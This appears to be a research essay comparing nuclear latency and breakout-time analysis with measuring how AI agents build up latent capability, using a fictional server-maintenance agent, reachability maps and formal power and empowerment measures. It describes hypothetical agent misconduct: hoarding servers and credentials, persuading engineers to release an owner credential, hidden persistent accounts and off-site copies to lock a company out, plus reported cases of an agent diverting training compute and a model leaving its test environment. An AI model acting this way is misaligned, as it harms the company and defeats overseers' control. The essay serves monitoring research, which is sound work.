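# Measuring latent capability buildup in AI agents before any harmful act

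## Latent capability in states and in AI agents

An actor has latent capability when it could soon do a specified harm but has not decided or tried to do it. The idea comes from nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, where governments have long had to judge countries that own most of what a bomb requires but have not built one. AI agents, which are language models inside software that lets them act, now raise a similar question. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user gives an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding system carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. The computing power, money and passwords an agent needs for useful work are much the same things it would need to do damage.

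Both fields therefore have a dual-use problem. A centrifuge that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and an administrator password that lets an agent repair a server also lets it lock everyone else out. Overseers who wait for an unmistakably harmful act may not see one until the bomb exists or the lockout is complete, but if they treat every centrifuge and password as a threat, they will nearly always be wrong. They can instead measure the buildup itself while it could still have an innocent purpose.

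### Nuclear latency and hedging

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is unsuitable. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the kind that sustains the reaction, according to the US Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas in a rotor, which separates out the heavier uranium-238. Reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium usually contains 90 percent, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*.

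The same technology can produce reactor fuel and bomb material, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. A first-generation bomb would take about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or more than 200 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment. High enrichment is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove that a state is building a weapon, because some research reactors use 90 percent enriched uranium to produce medical isotopes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

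The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which states began signing in 1968, is the main legal barrier. In the text published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. In return, the treaty affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

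The treaty assigns verification to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The IAEA uses accounting, inspection and surveillance, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It says the aim of safeguards is to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. States declare what nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check those declarations. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

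A state can still gather most of what it needs for a bomb without breaking these rules. Levite and Dalton (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that the treaty never defines "manufacture", and that its negotiators understood the consequences of this omission. Many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means to build one in an emergency. States have further room because the IAEA's formal mandate covers fissile material and related activities but not warhead design or missiles.

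Levite and Dalton separate three conditions that other writers often run together:

- Latency, in their narrow sense, is a by-product. A country builds an advanced nuclear industry for peaceful or other military reasons and ends up able to make weapons, with no plan to do so.
- Hedging is deliberate. The state develops relevant capabilities and holds back from using them for the time being.
- A threshold state has taken hedging to its furthest point and could produce at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to.

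Elsewhere, "latency" often means the ability itself, regardless of motive. This wider sense is more useful for measurement because inspectors can measure ability, for example by counting centrifuges, but not motive. Levite and Dalton make a similar point with the analogy of a mountain path, where day hikers and climbers headed for the summit look alike on the lower slopes.

Japan shows that a state can have advanced nuclear capability without apparent intent to build weapons. It has had plutonium reprocessing since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton judge that it could probably build weapons within months, yet they find little public evidence of active plans. Fuhrmann (2026) writes in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that Japan, Germany and the Netherlands can all make fissile material, but that few if any foreign observers believe they have bomb projects under way. Taiwan was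 a hedger in the 1970s and 1980s, and its officials said quite explicitly that their goal was to reach the nuclear threshold.

A secret weapons programme is different because the state has already decided to build weapons and is hiding the work. In 1977 Soviet and US intelligence discovered a South African test site in the Kalahari desert. The two governments pressed South Africa to stop, but it continued in secret and acquired a handful of weapons.

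Iran is the hard case. The IAEA and Western governments say it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran insists that its work has always been peaceful. Iran has accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to IAEA figures in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The agency's director general has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this does not mean it has one. Inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

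A stockpile like that may be proof of intent in this case, but inferring intent this way has often been wrong. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, Levite (2019) asked why so few of the states widely believed to be seeking the bomb ever got it. Levite argues that this is partly because analysts were too alarmist and saw a wish for weapons where little or none existed.

### Holdings, skill and propensity

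An AI agent's "capability" can mean its holdings, its skill or its propensity, none of which is a threat alone. Holdings are what the agent has at its disposal at a given moment: compute, money, credentials, tools, stored data and running copies of itself. Skill is what the underlying model can do with given holdings. Propensity is how often the agent acts in a certain way when it has the chance.

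Take holdings first. Imagine a simple backup agent in a hospital, with a password to every machine in the building. Its holdings are alarming on paper. But the model behind it can do little more than copy files on a schedule, and it could not plan an attack if the opportunity arose. (Someone who stole the password could, which is a good reason to protect it, but then the skill is the thief's.)

A model may be able to write working code to break into corporate networks but have nothing to use that skill on. For example, it could be running on a sealed test machine with no network connection and no credentials, which the testers wipe every evening.

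*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a real example of propensity from earlier research. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys in a game. When they moved it to a setting with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent had a strong tendency to hoard, but this threatened nobody because the keys fit only chests in a game.

An agent's latent capability depends on both its holdings and its skill. If a company replaces the model behind an agent with a better one, the agent's latent capability can jump overnight even though its budget, passwords and servers stay the same, so an inventory of holdings would miss the increase. Propensity, which is how likely the agent is to use what it has, is separate from latent capability.

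### Why many goals make extra resources useful

The worry that agents might gather resources unprompted rests largely on an argument called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known statement in 2012. He argued that some things, if attained, would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The obvious candidates are money, compute, information and staying switched on.

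Tarsney formalizes the argument for an agent whose ultimate goal is unknown. Tarsney represents the goal by a utility function *u*, which gives each possible final outcome a score between 0 and 1 and is drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. A convergent goal is one that is rational to pursue under most of the functions drawn this way. Resources tend to qualify because they can add to an agent's options without removing any. If *L(A)* is the set of prospects still open to the agent after it takes option *A*, then the value of *A* is the best expected score in *L(A)*. When *L(A)* contains everything in *L(B)* and something more, *A* is worth at least as much as *B* under every possible *u*. For example, an agent that can have another $1,000 at no cost can still do whatever it could do before, so the money never leaves it worse off and often leaves it better off.

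The argument's main premise is that the agent is instrumentally rational, meaning that it reliably picks the best means to its ends. Tarsney adopts this in the standard form, expected-utility maximisation, and calls it a substantive assumption. Tarsney also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. Gaining resources usually has some drawback, if only the time it takes or the risk of getting caught, and many choices make some options available while removing others. The argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and an agent that patches servers is far from that position.

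Thorstad's deeper objection is that the usefulness of something to an agent's goals does not show that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank, even with no chance of arrest, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several aims may likewise pass up a useful resource because taking it would conflict with another aim. Even an agent that seeks some power need not seek a catastrophic amount. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related point from J. Dmitri Gallow's work in decision theory, that randomly chosen desires bias an agent toward certain choices but do not guarantee them.

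Thorstad seems right that the argument cannot support a forecast of catastrophe without much more support of its own. But even the weaker version matters for measurement. If resources are useful for nearly any goal, an agent with harmless goals has much the same reason to collect them as an agent with harmful ones, so collecting them is weak evidence of whether an agent's goals are harmful. Levite warned of the same problem with states. Whether agents take more than their tasks require is an empirical question. In at least one recorded case, an agent called ROME diverted computing power during its own training.

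### Caretaker, a fictional agent

In this invented example, an agent called Caretaker maintains the cloud servers of a mid-sized parcel company. It handles about 30 tickets a week, mostly for software updates, full disks and failed backups.

| Holding | Caretaker on its first day |
|---|---|
| Compute | 40 rented servers |
| Money | $6,000 a month; an engineer must approve any purchase above $500 |
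| Credentials | Four: to read logs, start and stop servers, install updates, and write backups |
| Tools | A command line, the ticket system and a company email account |
| Stored data | 2 terabytes of logs and backups |
| Running copies | One, plus up to three temporary helpers |

The concern is that Caretaker might lock the company out of its own servers and backups. To do that, it would need the owner credential, which can remove other users' access and which two engineers must agree to release. The owner credential is the bottleneck resource, meaning an input that is necessary for the harm, slow to obtain and hard to replace, as fissile material is for a bomb.

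Suppose that during a busy month Caretaker rents six more servers to clear a backlog of updates, each below the approval limit, and keeps them because next month's updates are already scheduled. It leaves one helper running to watch an unreliable disk. Late on a Friday, an engineer lends it a fifth credential, which can delete old backups, and forgets to take it back. Caretaker now has 46 servers, two running copies and five credentials. Every change has a ticket and a sensible reason. The agent is also closer to being able to do the harm than on its first day. No one could tell from the list of changes whether this is housekeeping or something worse.

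### Where agents differ from states

An agent can multiply some of its holdings by copying them, which a state cannot do with uranium. A state that wants another 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium has to produce it in specialised plants that are hard to hide. A password takes a moment to copy, and the original stays where it was, so nothing goes missing. The agent itself can also be copied. Identical copies share the same skill, so an overseer can learn a lot about all of them by testing one, at least while they have similar instructions and surroundings. For the same reason, a bad tendency in one copy is probably present in all of them.

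Agents are easier to reset. Caretaker's engineers can stop it, cancel its credentials and restore last week's version in an afternoon without negotiating, which no one can do to a state. But a reset only covers what the engineers know about, so it would miss a copy on somebody else's server or an account Caretaker had opened under another name.

A company can also inspect its own AI agents from the inside without negotiating access. By contrast, Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites and told the IAEA that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, Associated Press reported. The company can record every command, run the same model through a staged version of the job a thousand times, and examine the model's internal workings. It is less certain what the company would learn from the internal workings. Thorstad, who is sceptical of the catastrophe argument,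 accepts that even current systems remain difficult to interpret, and that an agent with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

Analysts define breakout time as the shortest time from present holdings to the ability to do the harm. It can be much shorter for an AI agent than for a state. A threshold state is three to six months from a device, withdrawal from the NPT takes three months' notice, and IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. If Caretaker obtained the owner credential, it could remove every other user in minutes with a short script. A log would show each command as it ran, but the engineer who has to read the log and respond might be asleep.

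## What to count: holdings, reach and formal measures of power

An overseer trying to notice a buildup like Caretaker's has to decide what to count. An agent can hold thousands of items, and most are irrelevant to any particular harm. Nuclear analysts had a similar problem with states, and their answers differed widely for decades.

### How analysts score nuclear latency

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists earlier estimates of how many countries could build a bomb, ranging from 34 to 69. The highest figure comes from counting any state with a civil nuclear programme as latent. The lowest comes from Stephen Meyer, who in 1984 scored countries on ten kinds of input to a weapons programme, including steel and nitric acid production, uranium reserves and the supply of explosives specialists. Richard Stoll later updated Meyer's data but dropped the uranium requirement, and the number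 of capable states rose sharply.

Indirect indicators like these can be badly inaccurate. On a later eight-point scale, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the top score in 2001. Each operated a research reactor, but none could make fissile material.

Fuhrmann and Tkach count the plants that make fissile material, because getting it is the hardest step in building a bomb. They include both enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. They started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, since a state without one was very unlikely to attempt enrichment or reprocessing. For each country, they searched trade journals, IAEA records and other public sources. They wanted at least two independent sources before adding a plant, and at least five before concluding that a country had never pursued one.

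They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. The released version of the data, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253 plants.

Each entry in the dataset describes a single plant, not a country. It gives the plant's years of construction and operation, technology and size (laboratory, pilot or commercial). It also records whether the plant had a military role, began in secret, came under safeguards, had foreign help or had owners in more than one country. Researchers can therefore set their own threshold for calling a country a latent nuclear power. Someone who doubts that Yugoslavia's laboratory-scale work qualified it can exclude all laboratory-scale plants.

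A strict threshold can exclude states that are able to build weapons. An earlier measure counted only states with large-scale fuel production, which left five countries and excluded South Africa, which had secretly built bombs. Israel and North Korea also made enough material for weapons without a commercial-scale plant.

Even a perfect list of enrichment plants would show a country's ability to enrich uranium but not its purpose. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, some countries are considering plants of their own for civilian use in case supplies fail. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028.

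### What makes a resource worth counting

Fissile material is a good thing to count because it is necessary for a bomb, scarce, slow to obtain, observable from outside and usually attributable to one actor. Steel and physicists are necessary too, but so many countries have them that counting them distinguishes almost none of them. Enrichment takes large, specialised plants. Zhang (2026) published a satellite image of a pilot centrifuge plant in China and estimated its capacity. Zhang also reported that two large Chinese plants begun in late 2024 would open in late 2026 at the earliest, a wait of about two years even though China already runs several plants.

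Fissile material is not always easy to detect or attribute. Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 21 built at least one plant in secret. The British and Dutch governments and German utilities jointly own Urenco, which enriches uranium in several countries, so its holdings are hard to assign to any one country.

The table below applies the same tests to what an AI agent might hold. The ratings are rough judgements about an agent working inside a company. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. Persistent access is a way back into a system, such as a hidden account, that still works after a restart or a password change.

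| Holding | Necessary? | Scarce? | Slow to obtain? | Observable? | Attributable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | For harms that need scale | Only in bulk | Minutes for a few servers, months for thousands | Yes, on bills | Yes, if each agent has its own account |
| Money | Seldom, as other holdings can replace it | No | Depends on spending limits | Yes, in company accounts | Usually |
| Credentials | Nearly always | Only the most powerful | Seconds to copy, longer if people must approve | At issue, but not when copied | Poorly, if agents share them |
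| Tools | Usually | No | No, a skilled agent can write its own | Partly | Usually |
| Model weights | For running outside the developer's control | Yes, unless the developer publishes them | Yes, under good security | On the way out, but hardly afterwards | Not once there are copies |
| Running copies | For harms that need scale | No, given compute | No | Only on the company's own servers | Poorly, as copies look alike |
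| Persistent access | For harms that must survive a reset | No | No | Poorly | Poorly |

Nothing in the table works as well for every harm as fissile material does for nuclear weapons. Credentials are generally poor things to count, but Caretaker's owner credential is a good one because the company's approval rule makes it slow to obtain. Enrichment is slow because of physical limits that persuasion can't change, but an agent might persuade two tired engineers to give their approval.

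A poor rating means that counting will work badly for a holding, but the holding may still be harmful. Persistent access, for example, fails nearly every test, yet a hidden account may be what Caretaker's engineers would most want to know about.

An overseer could also count only what an agent takes beyond its task's needs, as *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) does, but this measures propensity more than latent capability.

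### Reachable access

A list of credentials can understate what an agent can access, because one system often stores passwords for others. Reach is a better count because it includes every system the agent could enter with its present credentials, plus any it could then open with passwords found along the way. To compute it, a security team can draw each system as a point and each usable password as an arrow to the system it opens, then follow the arrows until they lead to no new systems.

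Suppose Caretaker's first four credentials let it into four systems: the log store, the server console, the update service and the backup store. An engineer then gives it a credential for a configuration server so it can repair a failed update. That server holds passwords for eleven label printers in the company's depots. The new credential adds only one line to Caretaker's access list but raises the number of systems it can reach from 4 to 16.

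This number is useful, and a company with good records can get it without watching the agent. But a label printer and a backup store count equally in it. Researchers have proposed two formal measures of what an agent could do from a given position.

### POWER: average success over many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper models the agent's world as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives every state a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

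Let *V(s)* be the total reward that an agent starting in state *s* would expect if it pursued *R* perfectly. The POWER of *s* is then

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over many goals *R* of [*V(s)* − *R(s)*]

Turner and colleagues subtract *R(s)* because the agent gets that reward for being in its starting state, which it cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1, even though the total reward grows without limit.

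Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end can only get the reward of its one state, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With *n* such states to choose from, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra state adds less POWER than the one before.

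In this framework, an action is POWER-seeking if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Such an action isn't necessarily the best choice for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can move to a state with POWER of 3/4 or to one with POWER of 2/3, and moving to the lower-POWER state is better for two-thirds of goals.

### Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can determine

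In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that doesn't depend on an agent's goals. In a 2013 introduction also titled *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani explain the intuition with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no wine to open, because it's good to be prepared. Empowerment measures this kind of preparedness. In principle it applies equally to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status or the sugar around a bacterium.

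The measure treats an agent's actions as a message and the resulting state of the world as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the most information that the next *n* actions could carry into the state *n* steps later:

Empowerment(*s*) = the maximum of [*H(S′)* − *H(S′ | A)*]

Here *A* is the sequence of *n* actions and *S′* is the state that follows. *H(S′)* is an onlooker's uncertainty about that state before learning the actions, and *H(S′ | A)* is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The maximum is taken over every way the agent could choose among its possible sequences. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer, and it is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to the state.

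In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the agent makes all *N* reachable states equally likely, and it then equals log₂ *N*. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) also explains. In a noisy world, an algorithm can still find the maximum, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so ten possible commands over six steps make a million sequences.

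We can treat the system Caretaker is logged into as its state. At each step, it either logs into one other system or stays where it is. It starts in one of its four original systems and can move between them freely. The table compares its position before and after it gets the new credential.

| | Reachable systems | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new credential | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
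| After, looking one login ahead | 5 | 2.3 bits | 0.83 |
| After, looking further ahead | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |

The printers are two logins away, so they count only over the longer horizon. In POWER, γ sets the horizon, with values close to 0 for a short one and close to 1 for a long one. One new credential has raised Caretaker from 2 bits to 4 but increased its POWER by less than a fifth.

### Estimates for language-model agents

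Real agents work in settings where nobody can list all the states. A web page can describe the same situation in many ways, and a simple count would treat each wording as a new state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method that converts the text an agent reads and writes into lists of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains one network to recognise a later observation from the present one alone, and another to do so from the present observation and the agent's action. The more the action helps the second network recognise the later observation, the higher the estimate of the agent's influence.

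Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the agent's true empowerment. EELMA's estimates tracked the true values well, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, the agent's empowerment in the grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

The next experiment used WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, and four models that are now several generations old. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher empowerment tended to do better at their tasks. On the shopping site there was no relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. Across all the sites, the correlation between empowerment and task performance was only 0.39, although simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited, did worse.

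In the experiment most relevant to latent capability, Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them itself. GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. The weaker GPT-4o-mini never did. The researchers gave EELMA no information that logging in mattered, but its empowerment estimates averaged 0.268 bits when an agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when the details were invalid. True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error in the approximation.

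This is promising for monitoring, because an overseer can't list every important action in advance. But the login was part of the assigned task, and EELMA can't distinguish access an agent should have from access it shouldn't. Its scores can also rise when an agent is performing badly. In a customer-service test, small models invented many invalid tool calls, and EELMA counted the varied error messages they got back as influence. On a copy of the Reddit website, one model left the test environment for outside sites in about 40 percent of its runs, and its score went up even though it was failing its tasks. That increase is noise in a measure of competence, but a security team would probably want to know that the model had left the test environment.

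A deeper limitation of EELMA is that it can miss capability an agent has gained but not used. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most influence an agent could have from its current position, from effective empowerment, the influence its actual behaviour has. The paper compares a hiker standing on a peak, with every trail available, to a hiker walking down one of them. Latent capability corresponds to potential empowerment, but EELMA estimates effective empowerment from recorded behaviour. If an agent found a password, saved it and went back to its tickets, its EELMA score might barely change.

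Ji and colleagues know of no method for maximising potential empowerment that scales to large, continuous settings, and their experiments use small grid worlds. For now, a company that wants to know what an agent could do would learn more from mapping the agent's reach than from estimating its empowerment.

### Where the measures mislead

Both measures count harmless and harmful options alike. Eleven label printers account for most of Caretaker's rise from 2 bits to 4. Getting into the owner console is the one step that would make a lockout possible, but it would only raise Caretaker's reachable systems from 16 to 17 and its empowerment from 4 bits to 4.09.

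A more detailed description of the states would give more weight to the owner console, since an owner can change so much, but also to changes that don't matter. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and a robot chooses which of two sets of controls will work. One set is a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other set lets the person achieve any of the four goals but scores only 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches.

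The horizon matters too, as in the printer example. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as the horizon grows. POWER does settle, but it depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal in the average rewards only being in a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Ji and colleagues found that the choice of goals also affects what empowerment guarantees. In a world with a finite number of states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new goal if the possible goals favour no direction over another, but it may guarantee nothing if they are lopsided.

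Skill is harder to account for, because POWER and potential empowerment both assume that the agent makes the best possible use of its position. Turner and colleagues point out that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket would then have the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket would win. They therefore offer a version of POWER that counts only the strategies an agent knows. In their example, an agent's POWER rises as it learns, although its surroundings stay the same. The world has five final states, two of which are nearly impossible to find by trial and error. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent has POWER of 1/2 if it acts blindly, 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the states, and 5/6 if it can reach all five.

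A model update can have the same effect. A measure that assumes perfect play would give GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same score on the login test, though only GPT-4o got in. That score would be too high for the weaker model and might be about right for a much stronger one. A skill-adjusted measure would reflect the change, but only if someone tested the new model.

A more promising approach for an overseer is to measure power to achieve specific goals rather than power in general. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also discuss a measure that takes a list of goals and estimates how likely a person would be to achieve each one if they tried. They want to protect the power of human users, but an overseer could list specific harms instead and apply the measure to an agent. This is close to the definition of latent capability, and it includes skill. However, someone has to write the list, which the more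 general measures were meant to avoid.

### Whether agents have a bottleneck

Harms would be easier to monitor if each depended on a bottleneck resource, as a nuclear bomb does. There is a good case that AI agents have no such bottleneck, because they can easily exchange one resource for another. An agent can use money to rent compute, use the compute to run more copies of itself, and have the copies do paid work. One password may give it access to others. A state that runs short of uranium can't make a bomb out of extra steel, but an agent with no budget might use someone else's servers. If an overseer counts only one of these resources, the agent can build up the others.

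Some harms may also have no decisive step. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that people can lose control to AI through many transfers of authority that each look unremarkable. In that case, monitoring any single credential would not be enough.

No single input is a bottleneck for everything an AI agent could do, and the same is true of states. Fissile material is the bottleneck for a nuclear bomb, but not for invading a neighbour. So the overseer should pick one harm, list every route to it, and look for an input that all the routes need. Even the bomb has two routes, through uranium and plutonium, which is why Fuhrmann and Tkach count both enrichment and reprocessing plants.

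Caretaker's engineers believe that every route to a lockout needs the owner credential. Suppose they discover that Caretaker could cause one without it, by sending out an update that changes the password on every server and then destroying the backups with a credential that can delete them. The owner credential would no longer be a bottleneck, but the engineers could still cover both routes by watching the owner credential and the one that deletes backups, without having to count things like label printers.

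How well this works depends on whether the list of routes is complete. Physics keeps the list short for bombs, and weapons scientists have had eighty years to look for other routes. In software, any newly discovered bug may open another route, and a better model may find one its overseers have missed. A short list of things to watch seems realistic for a narrow harm to a particular company, as long as someone rechecks it after each model update. It is much less realistic for a harm as broad as people gradually losing control. Even with a good list, the engineers would need to know the breakout time, because a credential that takes a week to obtain gives them more time to respond than one that takes a minute.

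## Breakout time: how long from holdings to harm

Once an overseer knows what an actor holds, the next step is to estimate how long the remaining steps to a harm would take. For states, this is called the breakout time, and governments have built negotiations around it. Analysts argued over Iran's breakout time for years, so they know the method's strengths and weaknesses well, and most of these also apply to AI agents.

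### How analysts calculate it for a bomb

For a state with enrichment plants, breakout time usually means the time to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include building the bomb. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, works through the figures for Iran shortly before its 2015 nuclear deal. The inputs are the size of the uranium stock, its enrichment level, the number of centrifuges and the output of each one. Analysts measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), and the calculation is a simple division:

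Breakout time = remaining work ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

Enriching enough natural uranium to weapons grade for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges that each produced up to 1 SWU a year, so it would have needed 5,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.56 years, or between six and seven months. But Iran also had tonnes of uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent, and starting from that would have cut the time to three months. If it had also switched on its 9,000 idle centrifuges, the time would have fallen to between four and six weeks.

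The starting stock matters so much because most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms. Going from 5 to 60 percent removes about 128 more, and going from 60 to 90 percent removes only four.

After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch published estimates of the minimum time a hypothetical secret plant with 3,132 advanced centrifuges would need to make fuel for five weapons. The estimates assume less uranium per weapon than the IAEA does. The last column shows the remaining enrichment work as a share of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

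| Starting stock | Uranium needed | Remaining work | Time | Share of work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22,425 kg | 19,464 SWU | 496 days | 100% |
| 5 percent enriched | 2,136 kg | 5,987 SWU | 153 days | 31% |
| 60 percent enriched | 167 kg | 561 SWU | 15 days | 3% |

A plant half that size would take about twice as long. These times exclude building the plant and installing the centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check how much of its 60 percent stock is still usable. But the table shows why that stock worries people more than the much larger 5 percent stock. An analysis by the Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes two physicists who describe enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work".

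### Significant quantities and inspection timing

Analysts usually take the target for the calculation from the IAEA. The IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. These amounts allow for losses during processing.

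The IAEA also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the state has already built and tested everything else. Timeliness goals then set how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of a significant quantity, and so how often they need to visit. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the goals from an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary.

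| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA aims to check nuclear material most often when a state could weaponise it fastest. It can allow more time between checks in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

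Cochran objects that the goal for metal is about three times the conversion time, so a state could finish its parts between two inspections. Cochran thinks the conversion estimate is realistic, and calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even if an inspector noticed the loss on the first day, the IAEA's staff would still have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council. Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons shouldn't be allowed to hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or to run enrichment plants.

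That would take away much of what the NPT promises such states. But Cochran's arithmetic is hard to dispute for the most dangerous materials. If the remaining steps take ten days, inspecting more often would help only if governments could also respond within days.

### What the Iran deal changed

Breakout time became the main public measure of the 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran's breakout time was two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. The Obama administration estimated that the JCPOA raised this to about 12 months for the deal's first decade by capping Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock. The US director of national intelligence gave a similar figure in January 2019, when Iran was still complying. Iran began to exceed the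 caps that May, a year after the United States left the deal, and by June 2020 estimates had fallen to three to six months.

During the negotiations, a study on an Iranian website claimed that Iran would need at least 18 months to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, redid the calculation using most of the study's own data. The study had counted inefficiency twice, which raised the enrichment work required from 6,000 to 10,000 separative work units (SWU). Correcting this gave 6.7 to 10.5 months. Starting from Iran's stock of 3.5 percent enriched uranium, which the study had ignored, reduced the range to 2.2 to 3.5 months, and including idle centrifuges halved it. Albright and Stricker then added some weeks for rearranging the machines, for a final estimate of two to three months.

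The gap between 18 months and two months is better evidence for Albright and Stricker's defence of breakout time than against it. The figure needs only a few inputs, mostly from IAEA reports, so outsiders could find each mistake and see how much it mattered. It also lets negotiators compare proposals that trade centrifuges against uranium stocks, which are otherwise hard to weigh against each other. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* makes the same point, though it warns against relying on the figure too much.

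### What the figure leaves out

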